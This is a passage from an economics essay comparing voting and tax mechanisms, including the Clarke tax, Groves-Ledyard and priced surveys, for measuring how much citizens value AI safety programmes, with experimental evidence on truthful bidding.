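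The five citizens would name $600, $350, $100, $50 and $0. If the price is $200, only two accept it and the programme fails. The government still has all five bids, so it knows the programme is worth $1,100 in total and that two people account for most of this value. With an ordinary vote at $200, it would have learned only that two people were in favour.

A citizen does best by bidding her true value, because her bid affects whether she pays the price but not what the price is. At any price above $50 and up to $350, exactly two of the others accept, so the third citizen decides. If she bids $150 and the price is $120, she pays $120 for something worth $100 to her. If she bids $60 and the price is $80, she loses a programme she would gladly have paid $80 for.

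Unlike Clarke's proof, this argument doesn't require a dollar to matter equally to a voter however much she has already paid. At each possible price she prefers either the programme or keeping her money, and an honest bid always matches that preference. Messer and colleagues still assume that people care only about their own gains and judge risks in the standard way, weighing each outcome by its probability.

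Voters who care about others may bid differently. In Messer and colleagues' model, a citizen who gives each other person's gain a weight of α compared with her own will bid

(own value + α × sum of the others' values) / (1 + α(n − 1)),

where n is the number of voters. Suppose α is 0.05, close to what they estimated in groups of three students. The first citizen then bids $521 instead of $600, because she doesn't want to impose a high price on the others, and the fifth bids $46 instead of nothing. If everyone has the same α, the total is still $1,100, but the bids show less disagreement than there really is. With millions of voters, the formula would bring every bid close to the average value. That result is hard to take literally, because few people care this much about each of millions of strangers, and they would have to guess the average anyway.

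Random-price voting is a poor way to make the final decision. Messer and colleagues designed it to measure values, not to choose the efficient outcome. The majority can still reject a programme that is worth more than it costs, as happens here at $200. The price is also unrelated to the programme's cost. The five citizens would approve the programme only at $100 or less, which would raise at most $500 of the $1,000 cost. Someone else has to provide the rest, because citizens who expected a second bill would lower their bids.

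A research grant could cover such a gap for a small group. But in a country with 250 million adults, a price $10 below the cost per person would leave the government $2.5 billion short. Each voter would also have almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so the rule suits small groups better than a national vote.

### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

Clarke's rule charges a citizen for the harm her bid actually does to others. The expected-externality rule pays her the gain that others could expect from her bid, given how their values are distributed. Kenneth Arrow published a version of it in 1979, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. Her payment depends only on her own bid, so the other citizens can fund it and none of them can change what they owe towards it. The payments therefore add up to zero.

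Suppose Canada and Japan are deciding whether to build a joint AI testing laboratory. Each country is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $60 million from the laboratory after paying its share of the cost, and each knows only its own figure.

If Canada reports a gain, the two reports have a positive sum whatever Japan reports, so the laboratory goes ahead and Japan gains $20 million on average. If Canada reports a loss, the laboratory goes ahead only if Japan reports a gain, and Japan's average gain is $50 million. Japan therefore pays Canada $20 million if Canada reports a gain and $50 million if it reports a loss. Canada pays Japan on the same terms. If only Canada reports a gain, it pays Japan a net $30 million, and all the money stays between the two countries.

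If Canada really would gain, an honest report is worth $120 million to it, counting both the laboratory and Japan's payment. A false report of a loss is worth $100 million, because Canada then has only an even chance of getting the laboratory. If Canada would lose, it also does better by reporting the truth.

But suppose Canada would gain and believes there is a 90 percent chance that Japan would too. Reporting honestly is still worth $120 million to Canada, but falsely reporting a loss is now worth $140 million, because Canada will probably get the laboratory anyway and can collect the larger payment. If Japan reasons the same way, both report losses and reject a laboratory worth $200 million to them.

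The main result therefore requires everyone to know how the others' values are distributed. It also requires that each person's beliefs about the others not depend on her own value. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition "very restrictive". They prove that a weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many possible values.

In the case of AI risk, even the weaker condition may be hard to check. A government that has seen alarming test results will value the laboratory more, and will expect other governments to have seen similar results. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet suggest that participants could use preliminary evidence to agree on an acceptable range of beliefs. A survey could supply this evidence, but it would have to measure much of what the vote is supposed to reveal. The rule is most useful for a small group that has made many similar decisions before.

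### The Groves and Ledyard rule

Groves and Ledyard balance the budget without asking anyone to estimate how values are distributed. Their rule is for choosing how much of something to buy, such as days of AI testing. Each participant requests a number of days, which may be negative, and the government buys the total. Each then pays

(cost share × total days) + (γ/2) × [((n − 1)/n) × (own request − average of the others' requests)² − variance of the others' requests].

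The first part of the tax is an ordinary share of the bill. The second part charges people for making unusual requests and gives them a discount when the others disagree with each other. The government chooses γ, which sets the size of these charges. With three or more participants, the charges and discounts cancel out exactly.

Suppose a day of testing costs $30, or $10 each for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and γ is $3. The efficient amount is 12 days, because one more day would then be worth $16 to Ana, $10 to Ben and $4 to Chloe, which adds up to the $30 it costs.

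| Citizen | Request | Share of cost | Charge or discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 days | $120 | +$6 | $126 |
| Ben | 4 days | $120 | −$12 | $108 |
| Chloe | 2 days | $120 | +$6 | $126 |
| Sum | 12 days | $360 | $0 | $360 |

Nobody can gain by changing only their own request. If Ana asked for a little more testing, her cost share would rise by $10 per extra day and her charge by $6, which together equal the $16 the extra testing is worth to her. The government can therefore calculate what one more day is worth to her by adding her cost share per day to γ times the difference between her request and the average of all three requests. It can learn the value of a little more testing this way, but not the value of the whole programme.

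Ana's best request depends on what the others request. Suppose each additional day is worth $2 less to her than the one before. If Ben and Chloe request a total of ten days instead of six, her best request falls from six days to five. Ben and Chloe may then want to change their requests. Hurwicz proved that any efficient rule that always balances the budget has this weakness.

Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, proved that there are stable combinations of requests like the one in the table. People still have to find one, and *Are Groves -- Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example suggesting that this may be difficult in an economy with many people. Small errors could cause trouble, because if each of 250 million adults asked for a hundredth of a day too much, the government would buy 2.5 million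 extra days of testing.

The rule would suit a few governments that fund AI testing together and can revise their requests over several rounds, but they might struggle to justify the bills at home. Chloe values extra testing least but pays as much as Ana, because her request is as far from the average of the other two as Ana's is.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

For a single binding decision, the Clarke tax is the best default because it works regardless of what voters believe about one another. Quadratic voting is more attractive when the largest Clarke taxes would be impossible to collect. Whichever rule a government chooses, the ballot needs the question about expected risk reduction.

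| Purpose | Rule to prefer | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A money figure | Random-price voting in small groups | Each bid is the highest tax a citizen would accept | Someone must cover the gap between the price and the cost |
| A binding decision | Clarke tax, or quadratic voting if a few people have very large stakes | Both can adopt a programme that is worth more than it costs despite a majority against it | Clarke's rule can produce huge bills, and quadratic voting needs voters to agree on their chance of being decisive |
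| A balanced budget in a large population | Clarke tax with equal refunds | The refunds hardly affect the incentives | Truthful bidding is only approximately the best strategy |
| A balanced budget in a small group | Expected-externality rule if members know how values are distributed, or the Groves and Ledyard rule if they can revise their requests | All the money stays in the group | Wrong beliefs or too few rounds can lead to the wrong decision |
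| Ease of explanation | Random-price voting for one programme, or quadratic voting with credits for a long list | Citizens name a maximum tax or divide up a budget | Credits give priorities but no money value |

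## Testing whether people report truthfully

All of these rules depend on how people bid. Researchers test this in a laboratory by assigning each subject a value for a project. They might tell a subject that the project is worth $13 to her and pay her $13 if the group adopts it. They can then compare her bid with her true value, which no government could do in a real vote.

An experiment can measure the share of bids that are exactly truthful, the average error, and whether the group makes the right decision. Suppose the five citizens, whose true values are $600, $350, $100, $50 and $0, bid $700, $300, $50, $100 and $0. Only the fifth is truthful, and bids are off by $50 on average. But most of the errors cancel, so the total is $1,150 instead of $1,100 and the programme rightly goes ahead. If everyone bids double their true value, the decision is still right, but the total is $2,200, twice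 what the programme is worth to them.

In a national vote, an error that everyone shares distorts the result far more than random errors do. If 250 million adults each miss their true value by about $1,000 at random, the average bid will typically be off by about 6 cents. If they all bid $10 too much, the average will be $10 too high and the total $2.5 billion too high.

### Truthful bids in the laboratory

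The first well-controlled tests of the Clarke tax were discouraging. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value. Fewer than 10 percent of the bids were truthful, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac had not expected such a large failure and could not explain it, and they concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

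Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that subjects couldn't see why truthful bidding was best for them. When subjects received only an explanation of the rule, 16 percent of bids were truthful. When they also received a table showing what they would earn from each combination of bids, the share rose to 47 percent.

Homma and colleagues gave subjects only the tables and did not explain the rule. Forty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played 20 rounds each, in pairs that changed every round, and earned about $33 for two hours. The project cost 20 units of money, or 10 each. It was worth 9 to one member of each pair and 13 to the other, a total of 22, so the right decision was always to adopt it. The results below come from their counts.

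| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly truthful bids | 232 of 800 (29%) |
| Bids within one unit of the true value | At least 693 of 800 (87%) |
| Bids that were a best strategy | 623 of 800 (78%) |
| Rounds with the right decision | At least 370 of 400 (93%) |

The share of truthful bids greatly overstates how confused the subjects were. Bids had to be whole numbers, and a bid one unit below the true value always earned as much as a truthful bid, so a student whose true value was 13 made no mistake by bidding 12.

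These harmless bids still matter, though, for measuring what the project is worth. Of the 400 bids by students with a value of 13, 167 were one unit too low. Another fifteen were bids of 20, the highest allowed, which offset nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. A few careless or extreme bidders can therefore hide a common tendency to bid low, or create the appearance of one.

The 2022 journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* adds an experiment in which students read an explanation of the rule with worked examples instead of a table. Twenty-seven of 40 settled on a best strategy, choosing it throughout the last ten rounds or in at least 80 percent of all rounds. With tables alone, 25 of 40 did so. A good explanation can apparently work as well as a table when there is only one other bidder, though Mori and Kawagoe's results suggest that an explanation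 alone isn't always enough.

Both versions also included a simpler rule, under which each person offers a contribution and gets it back if the offers don't cover the cost. With tables, the most common outcome by far was that one student offered 8 and the other 12, which covered the cost exactly and left each one unit better off. The pairs reached the right decision in 79 percent of rounds, less often than with the Clarke tax. But they kept more of the gain, because the tax often used up all of the project's value to them beyond its cost. When students read the rules instead of tables, pairs reached the right decision about equally often under the two methods.

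Students could easily find the 8 and 12 split because they knew each other's values, but citizens voting on an AI programme would not know what others would pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also tested both rules with the other person's value hidden. The Clarke tax then led to the right decision significantly more often than voluntary offers did, and students found its best strategies about as often as when they could see both values.

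### Why the best bid is hard to recognise

Mori and Kawagoe think people misreport because telling the truth is only weakly best, meaning that a false report sometimes does just as well. If the second of the five citizens cautiously bids $300 instead of his true $350, he is no worse off, so he has no way to learn that he made a mistake.

A group can also get stuck on a bad decision this way, as Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out. Suppose that in the Tokyo experiment the student with a value of 9 bids 5 and the one with a value of 13 bids 7. The project fails. If only one of them switches to bidding truthfully, it still fails and both earn the same as before. If both switched, the bids would total 22 and the project would go ahead. No pair got stuck like this in the 400 rounds with tables, but those students could see both people's earnings, which made it easier to avoid.

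People should learn faster under a rule that makes every lie lose them money. Groves's rule can do this when a group is choosing the size of a programme. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are buying days of AI testing, and each of them values every further day $2 less than the one before. If Ana overstates the value of each day by $6, the group buys one day too many and she ends up $3 worse off than if she had bid truthfully. If she overstates it by $12, she ends up $12 worse off.

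In a 2006 experiment, Timothy Cason and the three economists just mentioned compared a rule of this kind with the Clarke tax, using pairs of subjects and payoff tables. Homma and colleagues report that subjects chose a best strategy significantly more often when telling the truth was the only best strategy. They also cite a 2006 comparison by Paul Healy of five ways to choose the amount of a public good. Groups of five did best under a truth-rewarding rule from the same family as Clarke's, ahead of the Groves and Ledyard rule and voluntary contributions.

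This advantage nearly disappears in a large population. If n citizens have values like Ana's and one of them overstates the value of each day by d dollars, she loses d²/(4n) dollars. Overstating it by $6 costs her $3 if there are three citizens, but less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent if there are 250 million.

Even in Cason's Clarke tax experiment, many pairs ended up with bids that neither person could improve on alone. Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, suggests an explanation. If one person finds a best strategy, the other only has to find a good response to that bid, which is easier than finding a bid that works against every possible bid. This may be good enough for a pair that plays many rounds, but a citizen who votes once, against millions of unknown bids, has no known bid to respond to.

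The economist Shengwu Li has a stricter test for whether people can see that a strategy is best. Li calls a strategy obviously best if, at the point where someone might depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Honest bidding in a Vickrey auction fails this test. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. If she bids $100, she may win nothing. If she bids $90, she may win the item for $20 and gain $80. An honest bid would also win it for $20, but she has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

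The choice is much easier in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains. When the price reaches $90, a bidder who values the item at $100 can leave with nothing or stay until the price reaches $100 with no risk of losing money, so staying is obviously better. Hagiwara notes that people were much more likely to bid truthfully in a rising auction than in a Vickrey auction, and that this result inspired Li's definition.

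The Clarke tax fails Li's test. If the second citizen bids $350, his true value for the programme, it may fail and he gains nothing. If he bids only $240, other people's bids may still carry the programme, and he gains $150. Using an auction with a rising price would not fix this. Someone who leaves an ordinary auction gives up the item, but a citizen who stops bidding may still get the programme because other people supported it.

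People make mistakes even in decisions that don't involve anyone else. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment in which each person made a single decision, and choices that lost money were easy to identify. Such choices were common when subjects read fairly standard written instructions, but certain combinations of methods for reinforcing the instructions eliminated half of them. So a low rate of truthful bids under a complicated tax may be due more to how the tax was explained than to dishonesty.

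### Generosity, spite and unequal results

A subject can also understand the rule and still not want to earn as much as possible. In the Tokyo experiment, the student with the lower value earned 19 units whenever the project went ahead, but her bid affected her partner's tax. He paid 2 units if she bid 8, 1 unit if she bid 9, and nothing if she bid 10. She could lower his tax at little risk to herself by bidding one unit too high, since she would lose money only if he bid exactly 10.

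With tables, students in her position bid 10 in 70 of 400 rounds, possibly out of generosity. But they bid 8 in 224 rounds, three times as often as the true 9. A bid of 8 lowers the partner's earnings by a unit without raising the bidder's. Some students may have acted out of spite, or wanted to narrow the gap between their own 19 units and their partner's 22. Others may just have picked one of two equally profitable numbers, and we can't tell these motives apart from the bids alone.

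Concern about unequal results could also explain some of the low bids by students with the higher value. If such a student bids truthfully and his partner bids 9, he earns 22 units and she earns 19. If he instead bids 10 or less, the project fails and they both keep 20. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* calculates that he would prefer the project to fail if being one unit ahead of her bothered him more than losing two-thirds of a unit. That is a strong dislike of being ahead, and the paper offers this explanation cautiously because the experiment was not designed to test motives. In the version with written rules, three of the 20 students with the higher value followed this pattern of low bids, and three of the 20 with the lower value regularly bid too high.

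Messer and colleagues likewise found signs that people weigh other people's gains in random-price voting. In a national vote on AI risk, hardly anyone would adjust their bid to spare one stranger a Clarke tax, but many people might raise it because the programme could save strangers' lives. A government may want to count concern for strangers' lives but not concern for their tax bills, and the laboratory evidence mostly covers the latter.

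### Trials outside the laboratory

Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, had student fraternities use the Clarke tax for group decisions. Groups of 10 to 60 people found the process slow but not otherwise difficult. Many members appreciated that it took account of how strongly people felt, while others strongly resisted giving up "one person, one vote".

The process overturned the majority's choice in about a tenth of the decisions. These reversals added 2.25 percent to the net benefit available from deciding well, but the Clarke taxes came to 3.04 percent of it. Unless someone returned the money in a useful way, the fraternities would have done slightly better with majority rule. Tideman notes that the taxes would be proportionally smaller in larger groups.

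Nobody could see the members' true values, so the trial cannot show what share of bids was truthful or how large the errors were. It is also hard to be sure that the reversals were improvements, because a member who exaggerated and tipped the decision would look like one who cared a great deal. The trial does show that ordinary groups can run the procedure, and that some members will object to it even when they understand it.

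The Swedish economist Peter Bohm found a way to look for dishonesty without knowing anyone's true value. In an experiment published in 1972, he asked 211 people in Stockholm what they would pay to see a new television programme, which he would show if the amounts they stated added up to its cost. Some would have to pay what they stated, so they had a reason to understate what the programme was worth to them, while others would pay nothing and had a reason to overstate it.

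If people had been acting strategically, the second group should have given much higher answers than the first. Its average was 8.78 kronor, compared with 7.61 in the first. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only a few dozen people in each group, Bohm could easily have missed a real difference. Answers to a purely hypothetical question averaged about 10 kronor.

In a study published in 1984, Bohm applied the same idea to Swedish local governments, which could buy a new set of housing statistics. Half would pay in proportion to the value they stated, and half would pay a fixed fee. The average stated values of the two groups were again close. Officials spending public money on a product they understand are not typical citizens, but this is stronger evidence than a classroom exercise because the decision and the bills were real.

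Neither of Bohm's studies used a Clarke tax, but they suggest that people don't always misreport, even when a rule rewards them for it. This helps explain how a group can reach a sensible decision although few of its members could prove that honesty is their best strategy. It also means that honest answers in a trial of the Clarke tax would not by themselves show that the tax made people honest.

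### Preparing citizens to bid

A government that wants usable bids on an AI programme could prepare citizens as follows.

1. Run practice rounds in which the organisers assign each person a value and pay small prizes. Some people should stand to lose from the project, so that they practise bidding less than their cost share.
2. Give each person a payoff table for the practice project.
3. Test whether they understand the rule. Homma and colleagues' instructions for the voluntary rule, for example, give two pairs of bids and ask what each person would pay and earn. A test for the Clarke tax should also ask whether raising a bid raises the bidder's tax, since many people will assume it does.
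4. State the best strategy in plain words: "Bid exactly what the programme is worth to you. If you are acting alone, no other bid can leave you better off."
5. Repeat the practice rounds with new values, and record how far each bid is from the assigned value.

A payoff table for someone in the second citizen's position, with a value of $350 and a cost share of $200, could look like this.

| Sum of the others' net values | Result of bidding $100 | Result of bidding $350 | Result of bidding $600 |
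|---|---|---|---|
| +$200 | +$150 | +$150 | +$150 |
| +$50 | −$50 | +$150 | +$150 |
| −$50 | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| −$300 | $0 | $0 | −$150 |

The truthful bid, in the middle column, never does worse than the two false bids, and in each of the last three rows it does better than at least one of them. A citizen can see this without following a proof. The organisers should choose rows where the bid affects the result, because in the first row all three bids do equally well.

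A realistic table for a national vote would be less persuasive, because the others' net values might add up to anything from −$10 billion to +$10 billion, and nearly every row would show the same result for all three bids. The organisers should tell citizens this. Otherwise people will discover that the practice rounds exaggerated the importance of their bids, and may trust the rest of the instructions less.

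The plain statement in step 4 that truthful bidding is the best strategy is correct for the basic Clarke tax, but only approximately correct if the government refunds the revenue equally. Someone who follows this advice without understanding it may also abandon it when a neighbour suggests a clever way to bid. The organisers could test whether the statement affects bids by leaving it out for a random group.

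Once bidding on the real programme begins, nobody knows the true values, so the organisers need indirect checks. They could ask people to explain their bids, as Homma and colleagues did in every round. An answer like "I bid high so that it would pass" suggests strategy, while "I wasn't sure what to put" suggests a guess. The organisers could also look for people who bid the same amount on two very different programmes, or who always bid the maximum. Finally, they could use Bohm's method of giving two random groups opposite reasons to misreport. If the groups' average bids differ widely, people are responding to the payment rule as well as to the programme.

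Another check is to tell some people that the vote will be close and others that it will not. Truthful bidders have no reason to change their bids in response. This check works well in the practice rounds, where the organisers have assigned the values, but less well for the AI programme itself, because a citizen who hears that many people support the programme may reasonably conclude that the danger is greater than she thought.

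People who fail these checks should keep their votes. Someone who misunderstands the tax may still care a great deal about the programme, and excluding her would count her value as zero. It is better to publish the total both with and without the doubtful bids. If both totals support the same decision, the mistakes don't affect the outcome of the vote, although the estimate of what people would pay may still be wrong.

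### From small stakes to a catastrophe

None of these experiments involved a risk of catastrophe. Laboratory subjects knew exactly what the project was worth to them because the researchers told them. Bohm's television viewers had to judge their own values, but they had all seen television before. The Clarke tax rewards people for reporting their value honestly, but it doesn't help them work out what that value is. A citizen who bids on a 0.01-point cut in her risk of death from AI may pass every comprehension test and still have no idea whether the cut is worth $10 or $1,000 to her.

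People who don't know what something is worth tend to look for hints, and they may all find the same one. If the ballot mentions a cost of $100 per adult, millions of people might bid close to $100. Averaging would remove most random errors, but not this shared one. A practice round with assigned values would not reveal the problem, since everyone in it already has a number to report.

The subjects in Tokyo also had 20 rounds in which to learn. In the version with written rules, only about 18 of the 40 students chose a best strategy almost from the start, and another nine found one later. A vote on a large AI programme might happen only once. The share of subjects who choose a best strategy in their first few rounds is therefore a better guide to such a vote than the average over all 20, and practice rounds are worth the expense.

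In *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, a unit was worth 185 yen, and students were paid for only one of the 20 rounds, drawn at random. A one-unit mistake therefore cost about 9 yen on average, or roughly 9 US cents. In a national vote, an ordinary citizen's expected gain from bidding at all would be at most about 2 cents, so most people would have even less reason to be careful than the students did.

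The few people who value safety at $100,000 might face a Clarke tax of $50,000, far more than subjects have had at stake in any experiment. Some might bid less than their true value because they couldn't bear the risk of such a bill, even if they understood the rule. Others might exaggerate because they think the survival of humanity justifies a lie. Since a few of these bids could make up much of the total, these people's honesty matters more than the typical voter's, and existing experiments provide almost no evidence about it.

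## Taxing a small sample and surveying the rest

An expected gain of 2 cents won't motivate anyone to spend an evening reading about AI. The gain is this small because 100 million other people are also bidding, so a government could increase the gain by asking fewer people to bid.

### Letting a sample decide

Green and Laffont (1977), in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, proposed running the Clarke tax on a random sample of citizens and using their bids to decide for everyone. All citizens pay their cost shares if the programme goes ahead, but only people in the sample can owe a Clarke tax.

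The table applies the earlier formula for the expected tax to samples of different sizes. Net values again average zero, with a standard deviation of $1,000.

| People who bid | Expected gain from bidding for someone with a net value of $1,000 | Typical sampling error in the average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $6 | $32 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $10 |
| All 100 million | 2 cents | None |

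In a sample of 1,000, such a person has about a 1 in 80 chance of being pivotal, compared with 1 in 25,000 in the full vote. But the incentive and the error are both inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so tripling the incentive also triples the error.

Sampling helps even more when people can't predict how the vote will go. A citizen who thinks the average net value could easily be $100 above or below zero expects to gain only about 1/500 of a cent in the full vote. In a sample of 1,000, the same uncertainty lowers her expected gain from $6 to about $2.

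How much the error matters depends on how close the decision is. If the true average is +$100, a sample of 1,000 will reject the programme less than one time in a thousand. If it is +$30, the sample will reject the programme about one time in six. In a country with 250 million adults, that rejection would forgo a net gain of $7.5 billion.

A few very large values make this worse. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 has a net value of $100,000. These citizens raise the national average by $10. About nine samples in ten would include none of them, but one who was drawn would add $100 to the sample's average. The typical error rises from $32 to about $45. A citizen with such a large value would also be pivotal about half the time if drawn, so the decision could depend on whether the sample included her.

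A small sample is also cheap to corrupt. If the average net value is +$100, a single bidder could overturn the decision by paying a Clarke tax of about $100,000 in a sample of 1,000, compared with $25 billion in a vote of all 250 million adults. An AI company that stood to lose millions could secretly pay one member of the sample to bid against the programme. The government would need to keep the names secret and probably cap bids, even though a cap would also reduce some honest bids.

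### Who would study the question

Green and Laffont also worked out how many people would inform themselves. In their model, a citizen doesn't know her own net value but can learn it at some cost in money or effort. If she doesn't, her best bid is the average she expects, which they set at zero. Learning her value brings her an expected gain of roughly

0.2 × r/√n,

where r is how uncertain she is about her value (as a standard deviation) and n is the number of other people who inform themselves. She studies the question if this is more than it costs her.

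Suppose r is $1,000 and the cost of studying the question is spread evenly across people from $0 to $100. In a sample of 1,000, the 158 people whose cost is below about $16 study it. If all 100 million citizens vote, the cutoff falls to about 34 cents and only one person in 300 studies the question. That is still more than 300,000 people, so the full vote includes far more informed bids than the sample.

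For this reason, the best sample in their model is very large, and in one case a population 100 times bigger needs a sample about 66 times bigger. The result depends on uninformed people bidding zero, which makes their bids harmless and easy to spot. Real people who haven't studied AI would guess or copy a number from the ballot. Green and Laffont note that if nobody can pick out the uninformed answers, the noise those answers add discourages others from studying, and beyond some point a bigger sample no longer helps. This second case fits AI risk better and is the main argument for a sample of about 1,000.

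Sampling doesn't help if the people who find AI easy to study also value safety differently. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 already follow the subject and have a net value of +$500 each. The other 800 would find that their net value is −$150 each if they studied it, but they don't, so they bid a net value of zero. The bids total +$100,000 and the programme passes, although the true total is −$20,000.

The government could pay everyone in the sample to study the question. Green and Laffont doubt that this would be enough, because nobody can check whether someone who took the money has thought about the question. The government can at least spare people much of the work by preparing one good briefing and giving it to everybody.

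### What can go wrong in a priced survey

A priced survey, which asks whether people would accept a programme at a stated cost, is much cheaper than a taxed vote. Suppose researchers assign prices at random and find that 70 percent of respondents accept $5, 50 percent accept $20, 20 percent accept $100 and 10 percent accept $200. If the most each person would pay is the highest of these prices they would accept, the average willingness to pay is $37. The 10 percent who accept $200 account for $20 of that average, and the survey can't show whether they would also have accepted $2,000. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that chance in how prices are assigned can also have a surprisingly large effect on the estimate.

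The best-known complaint about surveys is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe the conventional view that people overstate what they would pay, though some studies have found the opposite. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, compared real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger. The bias differed significantly between these places, and people in Niger understated what they would pay, so a government can't correct for the bias by dividing every answer by two.

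For AI risk, a worse problem is that answers may hardly depend on the size of the risk. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009), Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer, and others read that it was gruesome and intensely painful. These are the average answers at Harvard.

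| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

The larger risk is ten times the smaller one, so eliminating it should be worth about ten times as much. Students' answers put it at four times as much with the plain description and nearly the same amount with the vivid one. Dividing the vivid answers by the risk gives $25 million per case of cancer avoided for the larger risk and $212 million for the smaller. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, but a similar test at Chicago found a similar pattern.

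People may ignore differences in probability even when a payment rule rewards honesty. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students how much they would have to be paid to accept a painful electric shock, under a rule that made it best to answer truthfully. The median answer was $50 for a certain shock and $50 for a 1 percent chance of one. So even if a Clarke tax corrected exaggeration, people might bid about the same for a risk reduction of 0.01 percentage points as for one of 0.001 points.

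Some respondents also object to the premise of the question. A woman who thinks AI companies should pay for safety may reject a $20 tax even though the programme is worth $200 to her. Researchers call this a protest answer. If they count it as a value of zero, they understate what safety is worth, and if they drop it, they assume that she values safety about as much as the people who answered normally. She would vote no, so her answer is accurate for predicting a vote but misleading as a measure of value.

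In 1993, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration convened a panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to advise on whether such surveys could put a price on damage such as oil spills. The panel thought they could give courts a starting point for assessing damage if researchers followed its recommendations. These included interviewing people face to face, asking for a yes-or-no vote at a stated price, and reminding respondents of their budgets and of other things they could buy. Researchers should also ask people why they answered as they did, which helps to identify protests, and check that people would pay more for more of the good. This last check is the most important one for AI risk and probably the hardest to pass.

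### When a yes-or-no answer can be truthful

Theodore Groves, whose payment rules include Clarke's, and the economist Richard Carson object to treating all surveys as hypothetical. Poe and Vossler explain that Groves and Carson distinguish surveys that respondents think might influence policy from those that respondents think will change nothing. In the second kind, every answer has the same effect on the respondent, so economic theory can't predict what she will say.

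In the first kind, she has a reason to be truthful. Suppose she believes that each additional yes makes the government slightly more likely to adopt an AI programme and charge everyone $50. If the programme is worth $80 to her, a yes gives her a slightly better chance of gaining $30. If it is worth $30, a yes gives her a slightly greater chance of losing $20, so she does best to answer truthfully in both cases. An open question about how much she would pay would again tempt her to exaggerate.

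The argument holds only if the respondent cares about the outcome, the government can collect the money from everyone, the question covers a single programme, and more yes answers make adoption more likely. Her answer also must not affect what the government offers next. That last condition could easily fail for AI policy. If she thinks rejecting the tax will lead lawmakers to bill the AI companies instead, she should say no even if the programme is worth far more to her than its price.

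She must also believe the description. If researchers tell her the bill will be $50 but she expects $500, she will answer truthfully about a $500 programme, and they will record it as an answer about $50. Similarly, Tom thinks an AI testing institute would be nearly useless, so his answer won't show what he would pay for the stated reduction in risk.

In the laboratory, people usually vote correctly when a yes-or-no vote decides whether they pay. Poe and Vossler combined four studies in which researchers had assigned each subject a value for the project, and 556 of 603 votes (92 percent) matched that value. Most mistakes happened when the value was close to the price. However, one group of students in Northern Ireland often voted wrongly even with $2 at stake, and Poe and Vossler could not explain why. A yes-or-no vote is easier than a Clarke bid because a subject only needs to know whether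 the project is worth more than its price.

### Surveys against binding votes

Middleborough, Massachusetts, provided a good test outside the laboratory when its residents voted in November 2010 on a property tax increase to fund open space, recreation and protection of the water supply. Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, mailed surveys about the proposal before the vote, most of them before the media had covered it. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid provoking opposition, so few of the early respondents knew a vote was coming. The tax would have cost the average respondent about $21 a year.

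| Group | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Binding vote (8,166 voters) | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 50.7% |
| Respondents who thought the survey might count | 57.4% |
| Respondents who thought it would have no influence | 25.6% |

Overall, the survey came close to the vote, and the small difference could be due to chance. But about a fifth of respondents thought officials would ignore the survey, and they were less than half as likely as the others to say yes. The people with no reason to take the question seriously therefore gave answers that were too low, whereas the usual worry is that such answers will be too high. Vossler and Watson estimate an average willingness to pay of $28 among people who thought the survey might count and −$9 among those who didn't.

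Leaving out the doubters moved the overall prediction from 3 points too low to 4 points too high, but it reduced the average error for the town's six precincts from about 6 points to about 4. These beliefs also weren't randomly assigned. A resident who distrusts the town government may both expect it to ignore her and oppose giving it more money, so convincing her that the survey counts might not make her a supporter.

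*Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) describes a similar comparison, in which researchers ran a survey before anyone had scheduled or announced the vote. An earlier report, *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* (Johnston and Joglekar, 2005), found no evidence of hypothetical bias.

These results are encouraging for a priced survey on AI, but they cover local programmes that voters could picture. A vote at one price also tests only whether the survey correctly estimated the share of people who would accept that price. A survey could pass this test and still be very wrong about the few people who would pay $10,000, who matter much more for AI safety than for a town's open space.

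### Polls on AI

The prominent AI polls of 2025 and 2026 don't provide this kind of evidence, because they measure support for policies without attaching a price. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely US voters choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and mandatory government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. The pollsters set most options against the strongest objection to them, but none of the reported results includes a cost to the respondent.

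Like a yes-or-no vote, such a poll doesn't measure how much each person cares. If each of the 78 percent would pay $5 for the standards and each of the 8 percent would pay $100 to avoid them, the standards would have a negative total value.

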